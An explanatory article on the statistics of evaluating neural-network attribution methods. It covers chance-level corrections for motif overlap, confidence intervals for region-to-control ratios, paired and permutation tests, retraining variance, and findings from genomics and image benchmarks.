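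To judge a best window, we need to compare it with windows from a control, not with the average background. The motif-finding tool TF-MoDISco does roughly this. According to the *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (2018), it sums the importance scores in every sliding window of the real sequences and can do the same for dinucleotide-shuffled sequences. It then estimates, for each possible threshold, what fraction of the windows scoring above that threshold would be false discoveries.

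### Methods that favour certain positions

An uninformative map might highlight the same place in every input instead of random places. Its score will then depend on where the informative regions tend to be.

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, compared attribution methods on instructional videos in which annotators had marked when a step took place. One of their measures is the fraction of clips whose highest-scoring frame falls within the marked step. They included two maps, Random and Centre, that ignore the video. With the smallest of their three models, Random scored 0.503 and Centre scored 0.073. Integrated gradients scored 0.470, which is slightly below chance if Random is the baseline but more than six times chance if Centre is.

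Centre sometimes does better than Random. Trędowicz and colleagues also inserted and deleted parts of each frame in order of their scores, and measured the gap between the areas under the two output curves. On a data set of people handling objects, Centre scored 0.101 and Random scored −0.031, probably because the action tends to be near the middle of the picture.

Real attribution methods have similar preferences. On 300 clips of 16 frames, Layer-CAM gave its highest score to the first frame 86.7% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so Random is the wrong comparison for a method like this. The model's design may be part of the cause, since it also scans the video backwards and the first frame comes just before the point where the classifier reads its result.

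Researchers who predict where people look in a picture have a standard correction for this problem. People tend to look near the centre, so a map that always highlights the centre gets a high AUROC when the negative examples are random pixels. The shuffled AUC instead takes its negatives from places where people looked in other pictures. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) explains that the centre map then scores 0.5, because it captures as many fixations from other pictures as from the picture being tested. However, the correction penalises a model for including the centre preference, even though the preference is real. The equivalent for attribution would be to lay the region outlines from other images over the map.

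Another option is to measure the chance level by scoring random maps. Han and Kim (2026) did this in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, for networks that estimate how much blood the heart pumps per beat. Their score is the fraction of the highlighted area inside an expert's outline of the left ventricle. Random maps scored 0.164 on scans of adults and 0.124 on scans of children.

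They argue that the outline's share of the picture, the usual estimate of the chance level, is the wrong value. Scoring uses a 7 by 7 grid, where a cell counts as ventricle if the outline covers more than 20% of it, and this can enlarge the region. But if the random maps highlight every cell equally often, their expected score is the share of cells that count as ventricle. A score of 0.164 corresponds to about 8 of the 49 cells, and counting the cells would have given the same answer. Scoring random maps is more useful when they have the smoothness and preferred positions of real ones.

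### Chance overlap for a motif

The overlap between the best window and a known motif has its own chance level. Let the motif and the window both have length $L$, and let the sequence have length $N$. The score is the number of positions the motif and window share, divided by $L$.

The motif can start at $N-L+1$ positions. If it starts exactly where the predicted window does, they share $L$ letters. If it starts one letter to the left or right, they share $L-1$, and so on down to 1. Adding up the overlaps for all possible starts gives

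$$L + 2\big[(L-1) + (L-2) + \dots + 1\big] = L + L(L-1) = L^2$$

Dividing by the number of starts gives the expected number of shared letters, and dividing by $L$ turns this into a fraction:

$$\pi_0 = \frac{L^2}{L(N-L+1)} = \frac{L}{N-L+1}$$

For $L = 19$ and $N = 512$, this is 19/494, or 0.0385. The formula is slightly too high, because a window near the end of the sequence has fewer ways to overlap the motif. If both positions are uniformly random, the exact value is 0.0380. In their genomics preprint, Han and Kim found that the formula agreed with simulation to within 2.6% for motifs of 6 to 25 letters.

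They then calculated this chance level for 268 transcription factors in UniBind, a database of binding sites. With 512-letter windows, it ranges from 0.0118 for 6-letter motifs to 0.0427 for 21-letter motifs. A raw overlap of 0.04 would therefore be more than three times chance for the shortest motifs and slightly below chance for the longest.

The formula assumes uniform positions, but researchers usually cut their sequences so that the binding site is near the centre. Han and Kim also simulate a positional null from the actual distribution of motif positions, which raises the chance level for the factor CTCF from 0.0385 to 0.0697. This higher value is the right chance level for a method that also favours the centre. An uninformative method that peaks at uniformly random positions still has an expected overlap of about 0.0385 with a central motif, however tightly the motifs cluster. The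 positional null is therefore a stricter standard, roughly the score someone could get by knowing where motifs usually are without seeing the sequence.

### Five transcription factors

Han and Kim apply these chance levels to a study in *Position* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML that argues that genomics relies on anecdotes to validate attribution. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers, and found that 86% used a single interpretability method and nearly half relied on visual inspection. They then tested five methods on three DNA models, using five transcription factors chosen as stress tests. CTCF and MAX were positive controls, on which any valid method should succeed. GATA1 tested resolution because its motif is short (about 6 letters, by their description). SP1 and TBP were meant to show whether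 a method could find a motif when the overall letter composition was also informative.

For each sequence, Zhou and colleagues took the window with the highest total attribution and measured its overlap with the known motif. For the model they plot in the main text, median overlaps were above 0.5 for CTCF, 0.2 to 0.4 for MAX and GATA1, and close to zero for SP1 and TBP. They didn't report a chance level for any of the five.

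Han and Kim trained their own models for the same five factors and used integrated gradients. They corrected each overlap $s$ for chance with the formula from the previous section, $(s-\pi)/(1-\pi)$, using the positional null as $\pi$. For CTCF, this gives (0.586 − 0.0697)/(1 − 0.0697), or 0.555.

| Factor | Role in the original study | Raw overlap | Chance level | Adjusted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
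| CTCF | Positive control | 0.586 | 0.0697 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | Resolution test | 0.502 | 0.0443 | 0.479 |
| MAX | Positive control | 0.339 | 0.0364 | 0.314 |
| SP1 | Composition test | 0.009 | 0.0478 | −0.041 |
| TBP | Composition test | 0.013 | 0.0531 | −0.042 |

GATA1 ranks second, ahead of one of the positive controls, and SP1 and TBP are at or below chance. Han and Kim conclude that the study's three-way classification does not hold after correcting for chance, and that the method recovers three of the factors but not the other two.

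GATA1 is already second in the table's raw column, so the correction doesn't explain its position. The correction changes the order only by swapping SP1 and TBP, which are 0.001 apart. GATA1 moved because it was measured again, with different models and a single attribution method. The summary statistic may also matter. Han and Kim report that the overlap for a given sequence is usually close to 0 or 1, so the mean and median can be far apart.

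Han and Kim also apply the correction to the original study's numbers, which they read off a published plot. Dividing by the uniform chance level gives 15.3 for CTCF, 15.4 for MAX and 13.3 for GATA1, so the three look equally good. But division favours short motifs, since a perfect overlap would be 50 times chance for MAX and only 26 times for CTCF. The adjusted scores are about 0.57 for CTCF, 0.29 for MAX and 0.28 for GATA1. MAX and GATA1 now score about the same and CTCF scores much higher, as Zhou and colleagues originally described.

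Zhou and colleagues used the three classes to choose the factors, not to summarize the results. They themselves reported that MAX did much worse than CTCF. They also reached much the same conclusion about SP1 and TBP, suspecting that background composition had confounded the explanations. In their guidelines, they recommend comparing attributions with random scores and considering shuffled sequences. Han and Kim endorse the guidelines but point out that the overlap results in the same paper have neither control. They also note that the GATA1 motifs in the study's annotation file are 11 letters long, which weakens the case for using GATA1 as a test of resolution.

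The scores for SP1 and TBP may be lower than an uninformative method would get. SP1's overlap of 0.009 is less than a third of even the uniform chance level, 0.0301. Han and Kim treat the negative adjusted scores as uninformative and say that the sign means nothing this close to zero. But they also report that the highest attribution for SP1 was at position 5, while the motif was at position 244. A method that puts its highest attributions near the start of the sequence will almost never overlap a motif in the middle, so neither the uniform nor the positional null describes it well.

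Han and Kim's preprint has not been peer reviewed and is inconsistent in places. The abstract mentions bootstrap intervals for the chance levels of two factors, but the results section correctly describes these levels as deterministic, since they depend only on $L$ and $N$. The caption of the five-factor table attributes the overlaps to Han and Kim's own models, while another caption and the limitations section attribute them to the original study. The overlaps probably come from Han and Kim's models, because the same values appear in a second table captioned as measurements on those models. Each value comes from a single training run.

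Comparing a result with chance can also make it look better than first reported. Zhou and colleagues measured how far pairs of attribution methods agreed on the 20 most important letters, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of letters on both lists by the number on at least one. The highest average was 0.494, for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. Two lists of 20 with that index share about 13 letters, although Zhou and colleagues took it to mean that the methods agree on fewer than half of the most important positions. Han and Kim put the chance level at 0.020 for a 512-letter sequence, so the index for these two methods was about 25 times what random lists would give.

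## How large is the uncertainty, and how is a confidence interval built?

A ratio measured on 50 inputs would be different on another 50. It could also change if we drew new shuffles, reran the attribution method or retrained the network. A confidence interval covers only the sources of variation included in its calculation, so an interval from one trained network doesn't account for how the ratio would change if we retrained the network.

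### Sources of variation

| Source | How to observe it | What a small variation would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Use other test sequences or images | The result holds for other inputs of the same kind |
| Shuffles | Draw the controls again | The result doesn't depend on a lucky shuffle |
| The method's own randomness | Rerun the method on the same input and model | Two people running the same code get similar maps |
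| Training seeds | Retrain the model | The result holds for other networks of the same design |

Some methods, such as gradient saliency and integrated gradients with a fixed reference, return the same map every time. SmoothGrad adds random noise and expected gradients samples its references, so their maps can vary between runs.

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured this kind of randomness for KernelSHAP and LIME. KernelSHAP estimates each feature's contribution by replacing random subsets of features with values from other data, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for randomly altered copies of the input. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, kept the model fixed, and then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band. Patel tried six sets of bands to see how far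 the score for age would move.

Patel also reran each method on the unchanged data with different random seeds. The score for age typically moved by 0.00036 with KernelSHAP and 0.00226 with LIME, and Patel used these values as noise floors. Banding the ages moved KernelSHAP's score by 2.4 to 59 times its floor in all six cases. LIME's score moved by more than its floor in only two. In one of the other four, it moved by 6% of the floor, a change that would have looked like an effect if Patel had not rerun the method.

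But a change below the floor can still be real. The floor comes from comparing runs with different seeds, whereas Patel used the same seed before and after banding, which removes much of the random noise from the comparison. The floor is the right standard for comparing two separate runs, but it is too strict when the researcher can fix the seed.

### Each input counts once

Pixel scores from one image aren't independent. They come from the same prediction, and a larger output tends to raise scores across the whole map. Neighbouring pixels also pass through the same filters. In the extreme case of a Grad-CAM map enlarged from a 7 by 7 grid to 224 by 224 pixels, all 50,176 scores come from only 49 values. Fifty images of that size have about 2.5 million pixels, and treating each pixel as a separate measurement would make the standard error much too small. Scores for nucleotides in one sequence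 aren't independent either.

Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a formula for the effect of such clusters. They use it for online experiments, where everyone in one organisation may have to see the same version of a product. With $n$ inputs, $q$ features per input, a total variance of $s^2$ and a correlation $w$ between features of the same input, the variance of the overall mean is

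$$\frac{s^2}{nq}\,\big[1 + (q-1)w\big]$$

The first factor is the variance for independent features, and the bracket is the correction. Suppose that each of 50 inputs has 1,000 control features and $w$ is 0.2. The bracket is then about 201, so the 50,000 features give as much precision as about 249 independent ones, and the naive standard error is 14 times too small. Even infinitely many features per input would raise the equivalent number of independent features only to 50/0.2, or 250, so adding inputs helps far more than adding features to each input.

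Deng and colleagues point out that the formula assumes clusters of equal size and spread, which is unrealistic. We can avoid this assumption by reducing each input to its mean absolute attribution in the region, $r_i$, and in the control, $c_i$. The sample then consists of $n$ pairs. If an input has several shuffled copies, $c_i$ is the average over all of them, because extra shuffles of the same sequence don't add inputs to the sample.

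Sometimes inputs aren't independent, as with overlapping windows from one stretch of the genome or frames from one video. The whole stretch or video should then count as one observation.

### Ratio of means or mean of ratios

There are two obvious ways to combine the pairs. One divides the average region score by the average control score, and the other averages the ratios of the individual inputs:

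$$\hat R = \frac{\bar r}{\bar c} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r_i}{c_i}$$

They can differ enormously. Take four inputs that all have a region score of 0.60:

| Input | Region | Control | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 60.0 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.20 | 16.7 |

The ratio of means is 3.0 and the mean of ratios is 16.7. Nearly all of the 16.7 comes from the fourth input, where the control happened to be close to zero.

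The mean of ratios is higher even without such an extreme case. If the control is 0.1 in one input and 0.3 in another, it averages 0.2, and 1/0.2 is 5. But 1/0.1 and 1/0.3 average 6.7, because a low denominator raises the ratio by more than an equally high one lowers it. Write $k_r$ and $k_c$ for the standard deviations of the region and control scores across inputs, each divided by its mean, and $\rho$ for the correlation between the two scores. The mean of ratios is then approximately

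$$R\,\big(1 + k_c^2 - \rho\,k_r k_c\big)$$

The bias is upward unless $\rho k_r$ exceeds $k_c$, which requires a strong correlation and a control that varies less than the region.

As an example for the rest of this section, take 50 inputs whose region scores have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Their control scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and the correlation is 0.5. Then $k_r$ is 0.5, $k_c$ is 0.75 and $\hat R$ is 3.0. The approximation puts the mean of ratios at 4.1. (The exact value depends on the shape of the distributions. It is 3.9 if the scores are log-normal.)

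More inputs don't remove this bias. The ratio of means is also biased, but its bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and is only about 0.02 in the example. Deng and colleagues give a correction for it, but their printed algorithm adds the correction when it should subtract it.

In *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, Franz (2007) found that nearly all the published studies examined used the mean of ratios. In simulations with normally distributed data, its confidence intervals got worse as the sample grew, because they narrowed around the wrong value. Discarding the most extreme quarter of the ratios made the estimate less variable but still biased. Franz also found that the mean of ratios came out too low when the denominators varied a lot, but that happens because normal variables, unlike absolute attributions, can be negative.

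The mean of ratios is a reasonable way to describe the typical input, though the median ratio is better for this. In the four-input example, the median is 2.45.

### The delta method on log R

The delta method replaces a curved function with a straight line near the estimate, so that the variance is easy to calculate. It suits the logarithm of $R$, because $\log \hat R = \log \bar r - \log \bar c$, and a 1% change in either mean changes its logarithm by about 0.01. The standard error is

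$$\mathrm{SE}(\log \hat R) = \sqrt{\frac{k_r^2 + k_c^2 - 2\rho\,k_r k_c}{n}}$$

In the example this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 + 0.5625 - 0.375}{50}} = 0.094$$

The 95% interval runs from $\hat R\,e^{-1.96 \times 0.094}$ to $\hat R\,e^{1.96 \times 0.094}$, or about 2.5 to 3.6.

Some inputs have larger attributions everywhere, so region and control scores usually rise and fall together, which makes the ratio steadier than either score. Leaving the correlation term out of the example would widen the interval to between 2.3 and 3.9. Readers can't calculate the right interval from papers that publish only means and standard deviations.

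We can also apply the delta method to $R$ itself, as Deng and colleagues do for percentage changes and as *The Delta-Method and Influence Function in Medical Statistics* (2022) shows with code in the R language. This gives a symmetric interval, 2.45 to 3.55. The log version has the advantages that its lower limit can't be negative and that swapping the region and the control replaces each limit with its reciprocal.

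One shortcut is to divide every region score by the overall control mean and calculate an ordinary standard error from the results. Franz advises against this because it treats the control mean, which is a noisy measurement, as an exact constant. In the example, the shortcut gives a standard error for $R$ of 0.21 instead of 0.28.

The straight-line approximation holds only if the control mean is well away from zero. For a 95% interval, Franz requires the standard error of the denominator's mean to be less than a third of that mean. Here the standard error is 0.15/√50, or 0.021, about a tenth of the control mean of 0.20. Deng and colleagues tested the version on $R$ with 10,000 simulated data sets per setting. With 20 observations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value between 93.2% and 94.2% of the time, and with 200 observations coverage was very close to 95%. All of their settings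 met Franz's condition, so these results don't show how the method behaves near zero.

### Fieller's interval

Fieller's method avoids the approximation. If the true ratio is $\theta$, then $\bar r - \theta\bar c$ should be close to zero. The confidence set contains every $\theta$ for which this difference is small compared with its own standard error:

$$(\bar r - \theta\,\bar c)^2 \le \frac{t^2}{n}\big(s_r^2 - 2\theta\,s_{rc} + \theta^2 s_c^2\big)$$

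Here $s_r$ and $s_c$ are the standard deviations, $s_{rc}$ is the covariance, and $t$ is the critical value of the t-distribution, 2.01 for 50 inputs. The limits are the solutions of a quadratic equation:

$$\theta = \frac{b \pm \sqrt{b^2 - ad}}{a}, \qquad a = \bar c^2 - \frac{t^2 s_c^2}{n}, \quad b = \bar r\,\bar c - \frac{t^2 s_{rc}}{n}, \quad d = \bar r^2 - \frac{t^2 s_r^2}{n}$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.038, $b$ is 0.118 and $d$ is 0.353, which gives an interval of 2.5 to 3.7. The upper limit is slightly higher than the delta method's.

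The two methods give different results when the control mean isn't clearly different from zero. Then $a$ is negative, and Fieller's set no longer has two finite ends. Signed scores can easily cause this, because positive and negative values in the control cancel. Suppose the signed control mean is 0.02 and everything else stays the same. $\hat R$ is now 30, and Fieller's set contains every value above 10.2 and every value below −24.5. This is reasonable because the true control mean could be a tiny positive or negative number, so the ratio could be huge in either direction. If the region's mean were also close to zero, the set could include every number.

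The delta method on $\log R$ would give 4.0 to 225 for the same data. That interval is wide but looks usable, and it doesn't show that the data allow a negative ratio. Another formula that always gives a finite interval would not solve the problem. According to a theorem by Gleser and Hwang, which Franz cites, any such procedure can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level when the ratio's denominator may be near zero. In one published data set that Franz reanalysed, Fieller's upper limit was 498, while the other methods gave upper limits below 10.

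Reporting the ratio only when Fieller's interval is finite doesn't help, because the reported intervals can then have much less than 95% coverage. It's better to avoid the problem by using absolute scores, or to report the difference $\bar r - \bar c$, which has no denominator.

### Resampling whole inputs

The bootstrap estimates the variation by drawing new samples from the existing one. For a signal-to-noise ratio, the steps are:

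1. Draw $n$ inputs at random from the $n$ available, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep each drawn input's region and control scores together, and divide the average region score by the average control score.
3. Repeat several thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the ratios as the limits.

Keeping the pairs together preserves the correlation, so it doesn't need to be estimated. Drawing pixels instead of inputs would again wrongly treat the pixels as independent.

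The bootstrap doesn't need a normal distribution, which helps because attributions are often skewed. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2019), in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations*, prove that the percentile version works in large samples, even in a setting where the denominator's expected value shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. They also prove that in finite samples no method can guarantee every confidence level for all ratios, and they propose an index for judging when to trust the delta method. In Franz's simulations, coverage was slightly low with fewer than 15 observations, and errors were larger when the denominator was near zero. For skewed data, Franz prefers Hwang's bootstrap, which resamples the test statistic behind Fieller's method and can therefore return an unbounded set.

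Absolute scores can still produce an unreliable interval if a method gives most controls a score of exactly zero. Suppose that 45 of the 50 inputs have a control score of zero and the other five share the same positive score. The standard error of the control mean is then 43% of the mean, which is too large to meet Franz's condition. About 1 in 200 bootstrap samples would contain none of the five, and their ratio would be infinite. The 97.5th percentile would still be finite, but it would depend on how often those five inputs were drawn.

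### Comparing two methods on the same inputs

Suppose a second attribution method has a ratio of 3.66 on the same 50 inputs, with the same standard error of 0.094 on the log scale. The difference in $\log R$ is 0.20, so the second ratio is 22% higher. Its interval is about 3.0 to 4.4, which overlaps the first method's 2.5 to 3.6.

This overlap doesn't settle whether the methods differ. Inputs with clear evidence tend to give high ratios under both methods, so the two estimates err in the same direction. If their errors have correlation $\gamma$ and equal standard errors, the standard error of the difference is

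$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \mathrm{SE}\,\sqrt{2(1-\gamma)}$$

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference divided by standard error | 95% interval for the second ratio over the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treated as independent | 0.132 | 1.5 | 0.94 to 1.58 |
| Paired, $\gamma = 0.8$ | 0.059 | 3.4 | 1.09 to 1.37 |

Only the paired analysis detects the difference. It needs no extra data, just the scores of both methods for each input.

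The delta method gives a simple standard error for $\log \hat R$. For each method, it is the standard deviation of $u_i = r_i/\bar r - c_i/\bar c$ across inputs, divided by $\sqrt n$, where $u_i$ is input $i$'s approximate influence on $\log \hat R$. The paired test uses the standard deviation of the difference between the two methods' $u_i$ instead. The paired bootstrap uses the same drawn inputs for both methods and records the difference in $\log \hat R$ for each resample.

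*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) follows this practice on 565 photographs, with 10,000 bootstrap samples and the same images drawn for every method. Its main localisation measure is the share of absolute attribution inside the object's outline. The share can't exceed 1, so it is safe to average over images, unlike $R$. On a vision transformer, a new variant of LRP had a share of 0.711 (interval 0.692 to 0.730), and the best existing method had 0.644 (interval 0.628 to 0.660). This gap would have been significant even without pairing.

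On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the shares were 0.719 and 0.711, and the paired test still found a significant difference. If the standard errors were similar to those on the transformer, the gap of 0.008 is smaller than one unpaired standard error, so an unpaired test would have missed it. A significance test can't establish whether a difference this small matters in practice.

These intervals account for variation between images, but not between training runs of the same network. The study used one downloaded copy of each network, so including variation from retraining could widen the intervals by an unknown amount.

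### Permutation tests and many comparisons

A permutation test gives a p-value without assuming any distribution. To test whether a method scores the region above the control, we can move the region's outline to a random place in each input, recalculate the overall ratio, and repeat this $B$ times. If $h$ of the recalculated ratios are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{h + 1}{B + 1}$$

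Adding 1 counts the real arrangement as one of the possibilities, so $p$ is never zero. With 999 repetitions, the smallest possible value is 0.001. The test has the same null hypothesis as the control, so scattering the scores of a smooth map would make $p$ far too small, for the reason given in the previous section.

To compare two methods, we swap their labels at random within each input and recalculate the difference in $\log R$. Raw scores from different methods have different units, so we first divide each method's scores by a single constant, such as that method's average control score over the whole data set, which leaves both ratios unchanged. Five inputs allow only 32 sets of swaps, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

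*Playing the Network Backward* gets its p-values from the bootstrap instead. The paper shifts the resampled differences to centre on zero and counts how often they are at least as large as the observed difference. For the pointing game, where each result is either a hit or a miss, it uses McNemar's test. This test uses only the images where one method hit and the other missed.

Benchmarks often compare many methods, and some differences will look significant by luck. Ten methods make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, we would expect about two pairs to have p-values below 0.05. Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, and as Patel notes, it doesn't require the tests to be independent.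 The paired difference in the example has a p-value of roughly 0.001, which is borderline for 45 comparisons because the first threshold is 0.0011. If the plan was to compare one new method with nine others, the p-value is well below the first threshold of 0.0056.

Trying many settings for each method is a less visible source of multiple comparisons. *Playing the Network Backward* tried 2,021 configurations, including 672 for the new method on the vision transformer. It chose the settings on 50 separate images, then ran the selected ones once on the test images. Picking the best of 672 on the test images would have favoured settings that scored well by chance, and Holm's correction for the methods in the final table wouldn't have accounted for that.

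### When the model is retrained

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, show how much a single trained model can mislead. They simulated 600 observations with 1,000 features, only ten of which carried signal. They then drew bootstrap samples of the training data, fitted a new model to each, and looked at the distribution of each feature's attribution. After 1,000 fits, eight of the ten true signals ranked in the top 12, and the lowest ranked 85th. After ten fits, eight were also in the top 12, but the lowest ranked 317th. After a single fit, only four were in the top 12 by their count, or five by their table, and the strongest signal had a score of zero.

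Xiang and colleagues rank features by $(1 - P_0)\,m^2/s$, where $P_0$ is the fraction of fits in which the feature's score is zero, $m$ is the median of its non-zero scores, and $s$ is the standard deviation across fits. They call $m/s$ a signal-to-noise ratio, but it measures whether a feature's importance is stable, not whether it exceeds a control. An irrelevant feature would have a high $m/s$ if every model gave it similar importance. Their procedure varies the training data but not the training seed, and they leave randomness in the model itself to future work.

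With several training seeds, the uncertainty has more than one level. Suppose that we train $S$ networks, test them all on the same $n$ inputs, draw $K$ shuffles per input for each network, and average $\log R$ over the networks. Ignoring interactions, the variance of that average is about

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{input}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{shuffle}}^2}{nSK}$$

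More inputs reduce the second and third terms but not the first. In the worked example, the inputs and shuffles together contribute 0.4375/50 to the variance. If $\log R$ also has a standard deviation of 0.15 between networks, the standard error with three networks is 0.127. Going from 50 to 5,000 inputs lowers it only to 0.087, and it can't go below that without more networks.

Nested resampling includes every level in one interval:

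1. Draw $S$ networks with replacement from the $S$ trained ones.
2. Draw $n$ inputs with replacement, and use the same drawn inputs for every network, since the networks shared their test data. If each network had its own test data, draw the inputs separately for each.
3. For each network and input, draw the shuffles with replacement, along with the reruns if the method is random.
4. Calculate $\log R$ for each drawn network, average the results, and repeat.

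To compare methods, keep the drawn networks and inputs the same for all of them.

The bootstrap works poorly with very few networks. With three, one bootstrap sample in nine contains the same network three times, and resampling gives on average two-thirds of the correct variance for the seed term. An ordinary t-interval on the three values of $\log R$ better reflects the uncertainty, because it uses a critical value of 4.30 instead of 1.96. If those values have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the average ratio is 3.0, the interval runs from 2.1 to 4.4, compared with 2.5 to 3.6 from 50 inputs and a single network.

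## What have comparisons of attribution methods found?

No attribution method performs best in every comparison. Gradient saliency, one of the least computationally demanding, does well when the control is planted noise but worse at locating objects in photographs. Few studies calculate the region-to-control ratio $R$. Most count the informative features near the top of the ranking or compare the same region in two models, and several rely on a single trained network.

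### Decoy genotypes

In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) trained neural networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants (places where people differ by one letter of DNA). The data came from about 300,000 UK Biobank participants. Nobody has a complete list of the variants that affect height, so there is no known informative region.

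Reynolds and Pan therefore added a decoy for each real variant as a control, made by shuffling the variant's values among the participants. A decoy is as common in the population as the original, but it carries no information about anyone's height. They trained a network on real variants and decoys together, and ranked all 1.17 million by mean absolute attribution over about 33,000 test participants.

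Suppose that the top 100 contains 80 real variants and 20 decoys. A real variant with no link to height should reach the top about as often as a decoy does, so about 20 of the 80 are probably there by luck. That leaves 60 out of 80, an estimated precision of 0.75. With $V$ real variants and $D$ decoys in the top group, the estimate is

$$P = 1 - \frac{D}{V}$$

An uninformative method would pick equal numbers of each and score 0.

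Reynolds and Pan measured recall by training another network with 400 artificial variants that they had linked to height, then counting how many reached the top 1%. The table gives both measures at that threshold. Gradient SHAP, the only new method in the table, estimates expected gradients by random sampling.

| Method | Precision | Precision with SmoothGrad | Recall | Recall with SmoothGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
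| Saliency | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.585 | 0.588 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.768 | 0.849 | 0.403 | 0.610 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.768 | 0.851 | 0.400 | 0.610 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.768 | 0.849 | 0.400 | 0.610 |

We can convert precision to a region-to-control ratio by replacing every score in the top 1% with 1 and every other score with 0. With all the real variants as the region and the decoys as the control, $R$ is $V/D$, or $1/(1-P)$. This gives 11.9 for saliency, 4.3 for Gradient SHAP, and 6.6 for Gradient SHAP with smoothing. The ratio ignores the sizes of the scores and depends on the threshold. For the top 20%, saliency's precision is only 0.355, which gives an $R$ of 1.6. The order of the methods is nearly the same at every threshold, with saliency first and the three unsmoothed alternatives last.

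Those three alternatives are almost the same method here. All of them compare each person with the same reference, the most common genotype, and give a variant a score of zero where the person matches it. SmoothGrad may help them because its added noise removes the zeros.

Saliency no longer leads on recall once the other methods are smoothed. All the methods found the 100 variants whose effect adds up with each copy. Of the 100 dominant variants, where one copy has the full effect, saliency found 99, while the other methods found 39 or 40 without smoothing. No method found more than 24 of the 100 recessive variants. Of the 100 variants that matter only in pairs, the methods found about 20, compared with one expected by chance. The standard linear test, which takes one variant at a time without a neural network, found 183 of the 400 variants, more than unsmoothed integrated gradients (160),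 but none of the recessive or paired ones.

Reynolds and Pan give no interval for precision, and the shaded band in their plot shows only the spread between attribution methods. But saliency's lead is too large to be explained by chance in which decoys reached the top. Its top 1% contains about 910 decoys, compared with about 2,200 for integrated gradients. If the variants were independent, the standard error of the difference in precision would be roughly 0.006. The true figure is higher because neighbouring variants tend to pass together from parent to child, but even if they behaved as blocks of 20, it would be only about 0.03, and the gap in precision is 0.15.

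Precision was measured on only one network, so retraining could change the gap by an unknown amount. Ten other networks, trained without decoys, show only how much each variant's score varies between networks. The standard deviation was typically 38% of the mean for saliency and about 45% for the unsmoothed alternatives. A supplementary caption instead calls saliency the least stable method, but its figures appear to be standard deviations in each method's own unit, which can't be compared across methods.

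The decoys also don't reproduce all the correlations in real DNA. A variant with no effect of its own can predict height because it is next to one that has an effect, and it then counts as a success. $P$ therefore estimates the share of variants associated with height, not the share that cause differences in height. Reynolds and Pan suggest using knockoffs, artificial features that keep the correlations, but these take much more computation.

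### Known noise and the plain gradient

Saliency had also done well in an earlier benchmark with a different control. Yang and Kim built BAM (2019) from 100,000 pictures, each with one of ten kinds of object, such as a dog or a backpack, pasted into one of ten kinds of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the same as guessing, while the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%.

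For the scene network, a pasted dog should therefore get less importance than the patch of scenery it covers. Yang and Kim counted how often this happened. Random regions gave about 50%, and saliency and Grad-CAM did best. In a separate test, they adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed the network's output. Most methods still gave the region much more importance in over 80% of the pictures. The exceptions were again saliency and Grad-CAM.

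Yang and Kim suspect that multiplying by the input is partly responsible, since a conspicuous object can then get a high score even if it doesn't affect the network's output. The same explanation could apply to the height models, where all three methods compared with saliency multiply by the difference from the reference.

*ChaosMining* (2024) compares saliency, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and feature ablation, which removes features and records the change in output. In its simplest data, a formula with a few inputs determines the answer, and 100 more inputs are random numbers. Its images contain a small photograph on a background of either random pixels or flowers, and its audio clips have a spoken word on one of ten channels. ("Signal-to-noise ratio" describes the data in this study, as it does in *XAI-TRIS* (2023), an image benchmark with 16 methods and four noise levels.)

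Saliency did best on the formulas and nearly always on the images. Feature ablation beat saliency when the small photograph was always in the centre of a flower picture, perhaps because ablation removes whole patches at once. Integrated gradients did worst on audio. All four methods did better when the network was more accurate, so their results on a poor network are weak evidence of how well they would do on a good one.

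If $k$ inputs appear in the formula, the study measures the fraction of them that are among the $k$ highest-scoring inputs. The random inputs are a true control, but the measure uses only ranks. The image measure differs more from $R$, because it compares the smallest rectangle around the highest-scoring pixels with the true location. A single stray pixel in a corner can stretch the rectangle across most of the picture, but would hardly affect an average over the control.

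These results don't show that saliency is the best choice for every purpose. *ChaosMining* also used the four methods to select features for predicting whether bank customers were satisfied. Only feature ablation, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT consistently beat traditional statistical models.

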